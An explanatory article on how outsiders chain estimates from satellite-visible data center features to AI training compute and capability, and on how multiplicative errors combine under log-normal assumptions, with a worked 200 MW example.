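# Combining errors in chained estimates of AI compute and capability

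## How does an outside estimate get from a building to an AI capability?

A chained estimate of AI compute starts from something an outsider can observe, usually a data center (a building full of computer servers), and multiplies several uncertain numbers to estimate how much computation a developer could put into an AI model. Outsiders use this method because AI companies mostly keep the real figures secret. A satellite can photograph the building and the machinery around it, but the photo doesn't show which model the chips inside are working on, or for how long.

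The unit of the calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 1e26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures speed in operations per second.

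Governments care about these numbers because they have started to use them to set legal limits. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 1e25 FLOP of training compute, and laws in California and New York set one at 1e26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter limits: a ban on training above 1e24 FLOP, and no cluster larger than 16 top-end chips outside monitored sites. Anyone who wants to check such a limit without the developer's help has to estimate the compute, starting from the building.

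### From cooling fans to chips

AI chips produce so much heat that some of a data center's cooling equipment has to sit outside, on the roof or along the walls, where it is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, describes in its *Methodology* how it uses this equipment to estimate cooling capacity. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, the group worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, this gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling in total, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Permits are the other main source of evidence. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists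 the number and size of the generators.

The quantity to extract from all this is IT power, the electrical power that the computing equipment of a site can draw, without cooling and other overheads. In Epoch AI's cooling model:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. The estimate also depends on which power a source means. Epoch AI distinguishes four nested levels: the chips alone, the servers that hold them, all IT equipment including the network switches between servers, and the whole facility. The whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times the IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), so a data center that a newspaper describes as 200 MW may have only about 150 MW for IT equipment.

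Dividing the available IT power by the power needed per chip then gives the number of chips. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for AI training, draws 700 watts, but a server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, 1.82 times what the chips alone need. Epoch AI adds another 14% for equipment outside the servers. Each H100 therefore takes up about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power, and a megawatt supports roughly 690 of them.

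Few large sites hold only H100s, and Google and Nvidia chips do different amounts of work, so estimators convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak 8-bit speed, at 1.979e15 operations per second each. 8-bit is a coarse number format that trades precision for speed, and to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most of the largest training runs now use it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) instead follows the definition in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which uses the H100's 16-bit speed of 989e12 operations per second. One H100 is one H100e under either rule, but a day of its work comes to half as many FLOP under the 16-bit rule, so a reader who mixes the two conventions adds a factor-of-two error to any real uncertainty in the estimate.

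The number of H100e per megawatt depends on the age of the chips. Energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the same electricity supply can run about twice the computing capacity with chips two years newer. Parshall's figures put server power at about 1.28 kilowatts per H100, and about 0.66 per H100e for Nvidia's newer, liquid-cooled GB200 design. A photograph of the roof does not show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened.

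### From chips to training compute

A count of H100e measures computing speed. Converting it to total computation requires three more numbers, all of which depend on how people use the hardware.

Estimating a training run's compute from a data center's capacity requires knowing the share of the site used for the run, how long the run lasted, and the chips' utilization, which is the share of their peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much of it they use, because AI companies rent capacity under contracts that are often secret. Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilization for large runs at 30–50%.

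The same page works through a small real case. OpenAI reported that it trained ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an older Nvidia chip. Multiplying 2,500 chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, by the V100's peak of 125e12 FLOP/s and by an assumed utilization of 0.3 gives 8.1e21 FLOP. Here the developer had supplied the chips and the time. An outsider looking at a building has to estimate those as well, and the full chain becomes:

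**training compute = IT power × H100e per MW × 1.979e15 FLOP/s × share × seconds × utilization**

A hypothetical data center with 200 MW of IT power shows how this works. Its numbers are typical, and each is a median, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below.

| Step | Median input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| H100e per MW | 945 | 189,000 H100e |
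| Peak speed of one H100e | 1.979e15 FLOP/s | 3.74e20 FLOP/s |
| Share of the site | 0.5 | 1.87e20 FLOP/s |
| Duration | 100 days (8.64e6 seconds) | 1.62e27 FLOP at full speed |
| Utilization | 0.30 | **4.8e26 FLOP** |

The figure of 945 H100e per MW lies between the roughly 690 for H100s and the roughly 1,300 that Parshall's number for GB200 servers implies, which would suit a building with more than one generation of chips. It is also close to the rule of thumb in Koopmanschap and Barten (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100e and treats 10 MW as the size above which satellites reliably find a site. At 200 MW, this building is well above that threshold. By Epoch AI's count, it would have nearly twice the capacity of the leading data centers of mid-2024, but less than a seventh of what the group projected for xAI's Colossus 2 in 2026.

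A calculation on the forum LessWrong, under *My picture of the present in AI*, uses this chain for a real estimate. It goes from 300 MW to 200,000 H100s to 4e20 FLOP/s, and then, with three months at 40% utilization, to 1.3e27 FLOP. That is 2.7 times the result for the invented site, although the two clusters are almost the same size. The difference comes from two assumptions about how the cluster is used, which a satellite image could not check. The forum calculation gives the whole cluster to one run, which doubles the result, and assumes 40% utilization where the table has 30%, which adds another third.

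### From training compute to capability

Two developers with the same training compute can end up with very different models because one may have better algorithms. Effective compute is meant to account for this. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's algorithms relative to a reference recipe, so an estimate can't be interpreted unless it names that recipe. Parshall puts current progress in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year. If the developer at the invented site is one year ahead of the reference recipe, its 4.8e26 FLOP count as about 1.45e27 FLOP of effective compute, which is what someone using the reference recipe would need to train an equally good model.

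The step from effective compute to capability is even less exact than the earlier steps, and the formula above leaves it out because capability has no natural unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) statistically combines many tests to put models and test difficulties on a single scale, so two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. An outsider can then estimate the typical score of models with a given effective compute, though individual models vary considerably around it.

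Some of that scatter became visible in December 2026, when Anthropic published internal training data. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An estimate that covers only the first stage would miss that difference. The difference is also a reason to check what a figure for "training compute" includes. California's threshold counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's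 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), whereas Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column of its database.

The same disclosure put most of the Claude models of 2026 below 1e26 FLOP, an amount of computation the invented site would complete in about three weeks. Outside estimators had guessed higher. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw this as a bad sign for agreements that rely on verifying compute. In the replies, Vladimir Nesov, who had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models at 3e26 FLOP, rechecked the chain of estimates for the mistake. Nesov's new guess assumes 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, a smaller model, less training data for its size, and hardware equivalent to 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000. Several moderate errors in the same direction were enough to produce the overestimate without any single input being wildly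 wrong.

### Why the errors are factors

Nesov's correction is expressed in fractions, "half" and "a quarter", and people who make these estimates nearly always describe errors as factors. They say "within three times", and rarely "plus or minus 2e26 FLOP", because the estimates are made by multiplying. If utilization at the hypothetical site was really 40%, training compute rises by a third, from 4.8e26 to 6.5e26 FLOP. At a site ten times the size, the same mistake would add ten times as many FLOP, but the increase would still be a third. Factors also make it possible to combine errors of different kinds. A surplus of 20 megawatts can't be added to a shortfall of 10 days, but 10% too much power and 10% too little time multiply to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, an error of only 1%.

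Percentages work well when errors are small. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models by a similar chain of multiplications, expresses each input's error as a fraction of its value. Large errors are better expressed as a factor, such as "three times more or three times less", because "plus or minus 200%" would allow a training run with less than zero FLOP. A range given as a factor stays positive however wide it is.

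An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 4.8e25 is one OOM below 4.8e26, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of an estimate. If an estimator judges uncertainty well, about 90 of every 100 such intervals will contain the true value, with about five true values below their intervals and five above.

An estimate with an interval factor of k, written ×/÷ k, has a 90% interval that runs from the median divided by k to the median times k. For example, if the median is 1e26 FLOP and k = 3, the interval runs from 3.3e25 to 3e26 FLOP. Measured in FLOP, the upper end is three times as far from the median as the lower end, but both ends differ from the median by the same factor.

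The distribution that matches this picture is the log-normal, the distribution of a positive quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed, meaning that it follows the familiar bell curve. Its width is the log-spread (σ), the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the quantity. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, the two measures of width convert directly:

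k = exp(1.645σ)

An interval factor of 2 corresponds to a log-spread of 0.42, and a factor of 3 to 0.67. The log-spread is less intuitive but much easier to calculate with, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Epoch AI labels the entries in its database of AI models "Confident" for a 90% interval of ×/÷ 3 (a log-spread of 0.67), "Likely" for ×/÷ 10 (1.40) and "Speculative" for ×/÷ 31 (2.09).

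## How uncertain is each step?

Epoch AI's three confidence labels describe the error of a final estimate. An outsider who starts from a building also needs to know the error of each input. The published figures for these errors are hard to compare because some are worst cases, some are 80% intervals, and some are "typical" ranges with no percentage.

Two conversions put them on the same footing. For a range with a low and a high end, the interval factor is the square root of high divided by low. A range of 50 to 200 MW, for example, has a factor of √4 = 2 around a median of 100 MW. If the range covers only 80% of cases, it has to be stretched. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.282 standard deviations of the middle, against 1.645 for 90%, so:

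k at 90% = (k at 80%)^(1.645 ÷ 1.282) = (k at 80%)^1.28

The same error in orders of magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of k. A factor of 2 is 0.30 OOM.

### IT power

According to Epoch AI, manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity of cooling equipment can be anywhere from half to twice what the group's cooling model predicts, depending on the conditions under which the owner runs the equipment. The group has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. In other cases it had a reference value, such as an IT power figure calculated from a known number of chips, and its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. Treating that range as a 90% interval would give a factor of only 1.24.

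The 77–118% range shows how well the model fits sites Epoch AI already knew about, and the error for a new site could easily be larger. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data used to calculate this range. Some of the reference values are also estimates.

In a further analysis, Epoch AI gives a more cautious figure, that an IT power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Dividing ln(1.4) = 0.336 by 1.282 gives a log-spread of 0.262, and exp(1.645 × 0.262) = 1.54. A factor of 1.4 at 80% is therefore about 1.54 at 90%, or 0.19 OOM. For the illustrative site, with a median of 200 MW, the 90% interval is 130 to 308 MW. If the errors are log-normal, fewer than one estimate in a hundred would miss by more than a factor of two, which fits reasonably well with the limit from the specifications.

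The figure of 1.54 applies only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly and the model covers it. Epoch AI's model does not cover Amazon's standard data center, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans on the outside.

A company's own figure is more accurate than a satellite estimate, but still not exact. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers, allows for rounding, for mistakes in the figure, and for a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities instead of IT power. The resulting 90% interval is 1,441 to 2,291 MW, or a factor of 1.26 in either direction from its geometric midpoint. In OOM, this error is a bit more than half that of a satellite estimate of one building.

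### Chips per megawatt

This step has the smallest error in the chain, because public data sheets list a chip's speed and its server's rated power. For the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic uses, Epoch AI takes a central value of 977 H100e per MW and multiplies it by an uncertain number with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 1.25. Since 0.8 is 1 ÷ 1.25, the interval factor is 1.25, or 0.10 OOM.

Most of the remaining doubt is about the age of the chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale, and a longer delay means an older, less efficient mix. In its model of OpenAI, which mostly uses Nvidia chips, varying this delay alone moves the result from 0.83 to 1.16 times the central value. Epoch AI widened the range for Anthropic because Google's chips add another unknown. The allowance for equipment outside the servers, usually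 14%, is also uncertain and could be anything from 0 to 35%.

The illustrative site uses 945 H100e per MW, which is Epoch AI's average for the Nvidia chips in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Individual buildings vary more than fleet averages do. An all-H100 building has roughly 690 H100e per MW, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,210 for GB200 servers. Both values are outside the site's interval of 756 to 1,181. The interval's factor of 1.25 is reasonable for a building that probably has a mixture of chips, or one whose owner and opening date narrow down which chips it has, but it is too small for a building whose chips are entirely unknown.

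Servers can also draw much less than their rated power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined readings from an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with benchmark data from a cloud company that ran up to 64 such servers together. The most demanding job averaged 7.79 kilowatts, 76% of the rated 10.2, and the highest reading in any run was 8.76. Energy estimates based on the rated power were off by 27–37%, while a statistical model fitted to the measurements had an average error of about 11%.

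How much this matters depends on where the power figure comes from. If the owner sized the cooling and wiring for the full rating, dividing IT power by rated power gives the right number of chips. If the owner planned for the highest measured draw instead, the same building can hold 10.2 ÷ 8.76 = 1.16 times as many servers, which is within the factor of 1.25. The error is larger if an outsider treats an electricity meter reading as capacity. According to Epoch AI, data centers typically consume 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. An average draw of 140 MW would therefore be normal for the 200 MW site, and an estimator who took 140 MW as its capacity would count 30% too few chips. This error always makes the count too low, so it calls for a correction to the median and not just a wider interval.

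### A site with few public documents

Most checks on Epoch AI's methods come from places where permits and company statements are available. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a harder case. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated mainly from satellite images that the campus had 81,000 H100e in operation, and they did publish a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The square root of 141 ÷ 36 is 1.98, so the interval factor is about 2, or 0.30 OOM.

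The estimate starts with the cooling model, which gave 286 MW for four buildings with dense cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye then had to decide which buildings were running. Three showed signs of operation, such as colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans, which appear in satellite images when the blades are moving. The fourth did not, and counting it would have raised the total to about 104,000 H100e.

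The next step was to work out how full the buildings were. The estimate uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the whole Horinger New Area, according to *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's database entry for the site. That reduces the 286 MW to roughly 216 MW, of which 170 MW was in operation. Finally, Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming a four-month delay before deployment.

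The illustrative site has no separate factor for empty racks. Even if its power and density estimates were both off by their full interval factors in the same direction, the combined error would be 1.54 × 1.25 = 1.93, slightly less than the published factor for Horinger. The illustrative site's factors therefore suit a country where permits are public and the chips come from Nvidia. Horinger has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or about 480 per MW, so an analyst who assumed the illustrative site's 945 per MW would have overestimated Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of two.

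The interval for Horinger covers only uncertainty about what the hardware could do, not about how Huawei's customers use it. The database entry lists 170 MW and 81,000 H100e as single numbers, so a reader who sees only that page can't tell that the true capacity might be less than half as large.

### Utilization

Epoch AI doesn't say how many training runs fall outside its typical range of 30–50%. If that is a 90% interval, it extends a factor of √(0.5 ÷ 0.3) = 1.29 either side of a median of 39%.

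The illustrative site has a lower median, 30%, and a wider factor of 1.5 (0.18 OOM), which gives a range of 20–45%, mainly because of the number format. A developer who trains in 16-bit and achieves a respectable 40% of the 16-bit peak reaches only 20% of the 8-bit peak that the chain uses, and an outsider usually doesn't know which format the developer chose. Interruptions also lower the figure if the estimator counts duration in calendar days, since chips do no useful work while engineers replace a broken server.

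Confusing two meanings of "utilization" can cause a large error. Newkirk and colleagues mention GPU utilization of 77–93% for most of the runs at Brookhaven. Monitoring software usually reports the share of time a chip is doing anything, and a chip can be busy all day while working far below its peak speed. Using 85% instead of 30% in the formula would almost triple the estimated training compute.

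### Duration and share of the site

For these two inputs there are a few disclosures, some press reports and a lot of guesswork.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is one of the better-documented cases. To estimate what it cost to train, Epoch AI used a duration of 90 to 165 days, because it thought the run likely began in May 2024 and ended in September. These are 10th and 90th percentiles, so they give an 80% interval with a factor of √(165 ÷ 90) = 1.35. Widening the interval to 90% raises the factor to 1.48. Epoch put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which converts to a 90% factor of 1.80, even though it had satellite imagery and another analyst's estimate.

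An outsider looking at an unknown building doesn't know the start or end date. The illustrative site therefore gets an uncertainty factor of 1.7 (0.23 OOM) for duration, or 59 to 170 days around the median of 100. This factor is a judgment, and 1.5 or 2 would also be defensible.

The share of the site is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated how much of Meta's computing capacity went to its AI lab in 2025, rather than to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show. It chose a 90% interval of 33–80%, a factor of 1.56, and called the choice "vibe-sy". For Google DeepMind's share of Google's capacity in 2024, it used 25–75%, a factor of 1.73, and described this as "a fairly unprincipled guess".

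Those ranges only cover how a company's chips are divided between its AI lab and its other businesses. A single training run may use far fewer chips than the lab has. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for a model called Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. If that run took place on the 100,000-chip cluster, it used about a third of the chips. At the other extreme, Epoch AI assumes that xAI used all of its two Colossus data centers near Memphis until May 2026. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of the first one, and satellite images would not show that change of tenant.

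The illustrative site has a median share of 0.5 with a factor of 2 (0.30 OOM), so the interval runs from a quarter of the site to all of it. The log-normal distribution fits badly here because it gives a share above 100% in one case in twenty. In its model of Meta, Epoch AI cuts the distribution off at 90%.

### What the confidence labels cover

Epoch AI's confidence labels for published models offer a rough comparison for the whole chain. Their 90% intervals span a factor of about 3 either way for Confident (0.5 orders of magnitude), 10 for Likely (1 order), and about 30 for Speculative (1.5 orders).

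Epoch AI chooses the label based on which details are missing and how much they could change the estimate. If a developer reports everything except utilization, the estimate is still Confident, because guessing a value between 30% and 50% adds little error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, said they trained it for a week on one V100 chip but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized circuits for matrix arithmetic. Those missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four, which is enough to move an estimate from Confident to Likely. The estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because its training time and hardware are known only from secondhand reports.

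Analysts assign these broad categories by judgment. A single label covers a model's training compute, its size and the size of its training dataset, and reflects whichever is most uncertain. A model can therefore get a label that indicates wide uncertainty even though its training compute is fairly well known. Under the same rules, an estimate for the illustrative site would probably count as Speculative, because no one has reported how long the run lasted or how many chips it used. It might count as Likely if the analyst trusted the power and chip figures.

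### The factors for the illustrative site

The table lists the interval factors for the hypothetical 200 MW site up to training compute, before any allowance for algorithmic efficiency. It omits the peak speed of an H100e, which has no error because it is fixed by definition. "Measured" means that someone has compared estimates with known or independently estimated values. Only the factor for IT power meets that standard, and the tuning makes even that evidence weaker than it looks.

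| Step | Median | Interval factor (×/÷) | OOM (±) | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 200 MW | 1.54 | 0.19 | 130–308 MW | Measured, with a model tuned on reference cases |
| H100e per MW | 945 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 756–1,181 | Assumed, from a range meant for a company's fleet |
| Share of the site | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25–1.0 | Assumed |
| Duration | 100 days | 1.7 | 0.23 | 59–170 days | Assumed |
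| Utilization | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.20–0.45 | Assumed, with a typical range as a guide |

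## How do independent errors combine when estimates are multiplied?

Multiplying the five interval factors of the illustrative site gives 1.54 × 1.25 × 2 × 1.7 × 1.5 = 9.8. This is far too wide if the errors are independent, because it assumes that every input is off by its full factor in the same direction.

Suppose an estimate is the product of two inputs, each equally likely to be double or half its true value. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Of the four equally likely outcomes, one makes the product four times too high, one makes it four times too low, and two make it exactly right because the errors cancel. With five such inputs there are 32 equally likely outcomes, and only two of them have all the errors in the same direction.

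### From a product to a sum

The exact rule comes from taking logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For the illustrative site:

ln(training compute) = ln(IT power) + ln(H100e per MW) + ln(share) + ln(duration) + ln(utilization) + a constant

The constant contains the peak speed of an H100e and the number of seconds in a day, neither of which has any error. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to measurement errors (usually called the GUM), notes that this step is exact however large the errors are.

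When independent errors are summed, their variances add. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, or the square of the standard deviation. If two terms differ from their means by d₁ and d₂, their sum differs from its mean by d₁ + d₂, and the square of that is d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂. Because the errors are independent, the positive and negative values of 2d₁d₂ cancel on average, which leaves the averages of d₁² and d₂², the two variances.

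Some formulas divide by an input or raise it to a power. Since ln(xᵃ) = a × ln(x), an exponent of a multiplies the error in the logarithm by a, and the variance by a². The full rule for the log-spread σ of the result is:

**σ² = Σ aᵢ²σᵢ²**

Here σᵢ is the log-spread of each input, aᵢ is its exponent, and Σ means the sum over all inputs. An input that the formula divides by has an exponent of −1, but squaring removes the minus sign, so dividing by an uncertain cooling overhead adds as much uncertainty to the result as multiplying by it would.

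Raising an estimate to a power can enlarge or shrink its error. For some AI models, *Hugging Carbon* has to estimate emissions from the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) alone. Its statistical fit makes emissions proportional to the parameter count to the power of 1.45, so an error of a factor of 2 in the count becomes a factor of 2.7 in the emissions. Where training compute is known, the exponent is 0.83, and an error of a factor of 2 shrinks to a factor of 1.8.

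An input that appears twice in a formula needs a single combined exponent. In the main formula of *Hugging Carbon*, more chips draw more power but finish the job sooner, so the number of chips cancels out and its exponent is zero. Treating its two appearances as separate inputs would add an error that the estimate doesn't have.

### The interval for the illustrative site

All five inputs for the illustrative site have an exponent of 1. Each log-spread is the natural logarithm of the interval factor, divided by 1.645.

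| Input | Interval factor (×/÷) | Log-spread (σ) | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.54 | 0.263 | 0.069 |
| H100e per MW | 1.25 | 0.136 | 0.018 |
| Share of the site | 2 | 0.421 | 0.178 |
| Duration | 1.7 | 0.323 | 0.104 |
| Utilization | 1.5 | 0.247 | 0.061 |
| **Training compute** | **2.9** | **0.656** | **0.430** |

The variances sum to 0.430, which gives a standard deviation of 0.656 in natural-log units. The 90% interval therefore extends a factor of exp(1.645 × 0.656) = 2.9 either side of the median. With a median of 4.8e26 FLOP, it runs from 1.6e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP.

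Multiplying the bounds would have given 4.9e25 to 4.8e27 FLOP. Each of the five inputs has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding its upper bound, so the probability that all five do so independently is one in 3.2 million. The product can also get that high in other ways, for example if two inputs are extremely high and the others only somewhat high, but the chance that the true value is more than 9.8 times the median is still only about one in 4,000. Calling this a 90% interval would be misleading, since it would contain the truth about 99.95% of the time. The difference matters in practice because the wide interval extends below California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP, while the correct one lies entirely above it.

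The gap between the two methods grows with the number of inputs. If n independent inputs all have the same interval factor k, the product has a factor of k to the power of √n, while multiplying the bounds gives k to the power of n. For example, five inputs of ×/÷ 2 combine to ×/÷ 4.7, while multiplying their bounds gives ×/÷ 32.

A factor of 2.9 is slightly narrower than the ×/÷ 3 of Epoch AI's Confident label, which seems too narrow for a site that would probably count as Speculative. Four of the five factors are assumptions, and if every log-spread were really twice as large, the combined factor would be squared, to about 8.6. The rule also assumes that the errors are independent, and errors with a common cause would widen the interval. It doesn't cover mistakes in recording or analyzing data, such as confusing 8-bit with 16-bit speeds, which JCGM explicitly excludes from what a measure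 of uncertainty is supposed to include.

### Why products tend towards a log-normal

The log variances of independent inputs add whatever the inputs' distributions, provided the variances are finite. The normal distribution matters only in the last step, where multiplying the standard deviation of the log by 1.645 gives the half-width of a 90% interval on the log scale.

If every input is exactly log-normal, the product is too, even with only two inputs. Real inputs are not exactly log-normal, but the product of many independent inputs still approaches a log-normal. This follows from the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many independent terms approaches a bell curve even if the terms themselves do not follow one. Multiplying inputs adds their logarithms, so the theorem applies to the logarithm of the product. Limpert, Stahel and Abbt (2001), in *Log-normal Distributions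 across the Sciences*, describe the same pattern in nature, where independent effects that add up lead to a normal distribution and effects that multiply lead to a log-normal one.

The sum of as few as three independent errors can be close to a bell curve, even when the individual errors are distributed very differently. In an example from JCGM, each error has a flat distribution, in which all values between two limits are equally likely and values outside them are impossible. When three flat distributions of equal width are added, 95% of the results lie within 1.937 standard deviations of the middle, compared with 1.960 for a true bell curve. At 90%, the figures are 1.661 and 1.645. The match is worse at 99%, where they are 2.379 and 2.576, so an analyst should be more careful with claims about very unlikely values than with a 90% interval.

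JCGM also gives the condition for this to work: the total variance must be much larger than the variance of any single input that is not bell-shaped. The illustrative site meets this condition only loosely. The share of the site accounts for 0.178 of the total variance of 0.430, and it is the input that the log-normal fits worst. However, the distribution chosen for the share doesn't much affect the result. If the logarithm of the share had a flat distribution between a quarter of the site and all of it, its log-spread would be 0.40 instead of 0.42, and the combined factor would still be about 2.9.

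The rule works much less well when the dominant input has only two possible values. Suppose an analyst knows that the developer used either the whole site or a tenth of it, with equal probability. The other four inputs have a combined log-spread of 0.50, which is too small to fill the tenfold gap, so the distribution has two separate peaks. The rule would give a single interval of ×/÷ 7.9 around a share of 32%. The true 90% interval around that point is ×/÷ 6.0, so the rule's interval is somewhat too wide. But the middle of the interval, where a reader would expect the most likely value, is only about a seventh as likely as either peak. It would be better to publish two estimates, one for each possible share.

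### The formula for percentage errors

Many fields use a version of the rule that works with relative errors instead of logarithms. For a product E of independent inputs xᵢ, JCGM's formula amounts to:

ΔE/E ≈ √Σ(Δxᵢ/xᵢ)²

ΔE/E is the error as a fraction of the value, so 0.1 means 10%. If an input has an exponent, its relative error is first multiplied by that exponent. The formula is called first-order because it ignores the products of errors. If two inputs are each 10% too high, their product is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the true value, while the first-order approximation gives 1.20, a difference that rarely matters. But if both inputs are 100% too high, the product is 4 times the true value and the approximation gives 3.

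The table compares the two methods for a product of two independent inputs with the same interval factor. In the first-order formula, a factor of 1.5 becomes ±50%, a factor of 2 becomes ±100%, and so on. All results are multiples of the median.

| Factor of each input | 90% interval, log-normal rule | 90% interval, first-order formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.87 to 1.14 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 to 1.77 | 0.29 to 1.71 |
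| 2 | 0.38 to 2.67 | −0.41 to 2.41 |
| 3 | 0.21 to 4.73 | −1.83 to 3.83 |

The methods agree when errors are 10%. When errors are a factor of 2, the first-order formula puts the upper end of the interval too low and the lower end below zero. For the illustrative site, it would give ±145%, or an interval from −2.2e26 to 1.2e27 FLOP.

The IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, recommends the same formula for national greenhouse gas inventories. According to its 2006 guidelines, the formula is reasonably accurate as long as the standard deviation is less than about 0.3 times the mean. For a log-normal, that corresponds to an interval factor of about 1.6. At the illustrative site, the interval factors for power, chips per megawatt and utilization are below this limit, but those for duration and share are above it.

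The IPCC warns that beyond the limit, the formula tends to underestimate the uncertainty of a product and misses the asymmetry of the range. An uncertainty of −65% to +126% might come out as ±100%. For the illustrative site, the underestimate is modest. If the analyst enters the correct relative standard deviation of each input, the formula gives 68% for the result, while the exact value is 73%. Drawing an interval of equal length on both sides of the estimate causes a far more serious error.

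*Hugging Carbon* applies the formula to large errors when it estimates the training emissions of 5,227 openly available models, many of which have little documentation. For the worst-documented group, it puts the relative error of the estimated training compute at 0.60–0.80. The errors it lists for the other inputs are 0.05–0.10 for chip power, and from 0.10 up to 0.20–0.25 for utilization, running time and emissions per unit of electricity. The paper states that the formula gives an uncertainty of ±90–150% for such numbers.

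The paper's published range doesn't match the square root of the summed squares of the listed errors, which is 0.63 at the low end and 0.89 at the high end. Simply adding the errors gives 0.95 to 1.55, which is close to the published range, so the paper may have used a plain sum instead. Its formula also includes data center overhead, for which the list gives no error, but this is too small to explain the difference. The paper also describes the range as "roughly 2-3× variation", which is more sensible.

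Another experiment in the same paper shows that relative errors can mislead even without the formula. The researchers took well-documented models, hid most of the information, and estimated the emissions again. With only the number of parameters, the type of chip and the local electricity mix left, 90% of the estimates for 123 models had a relative error of at most 1.92. An estimate with a relative error of 1.92 is 2.92 times the reference value, although the paper describes the result as within about a factor of two. Underestimates look more accurate than they are because their relative error can never exceed 1. An estimate ten times too low has a relative error of 0.9, compared with 9 for one ten times too high, although both are off by one order of magnitude.

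### Median and mean

For a log-normal, the most quoted "central" values are different numbers. The median splits the possibilities in half. The mean is the average over all possibilities, and it is higher because a few very large values pull it up. The ratio depends only on the log-spread:

mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2)

For the illustrative site, the mean is exp(0.430 ÷ 2) = 1.24 times the median. The median is 4.8e26 FLOP and the mean is 6.0e26 FLOP. The true value has a 63% chance of being below the mean.

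Two analysts who agree on the distribution of every input for a site can publish different estimates if one multiplies the medians and the other multiplies the means. The product of the medians is the median of the result if the inputs are log-normal, and the product of the means is the mean of the result if the inputs are independent. An analyst who uses an average share of 0.55 instead of the median of 0.5, an average duration of 105 days instead of the median of 100, and so on for the other inputs, gets an estimate 24% higher.

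The median is better for judging whether a single site is more likely to be above or below some value. Estimating a total over many sites requires the mean, because the expected total equals the sum of the sites' means but generally not the sum of their medians. Ten sites like this one would have an expected total of 6.0e27 FLOP, while adding their medians would give only 4.8e27.

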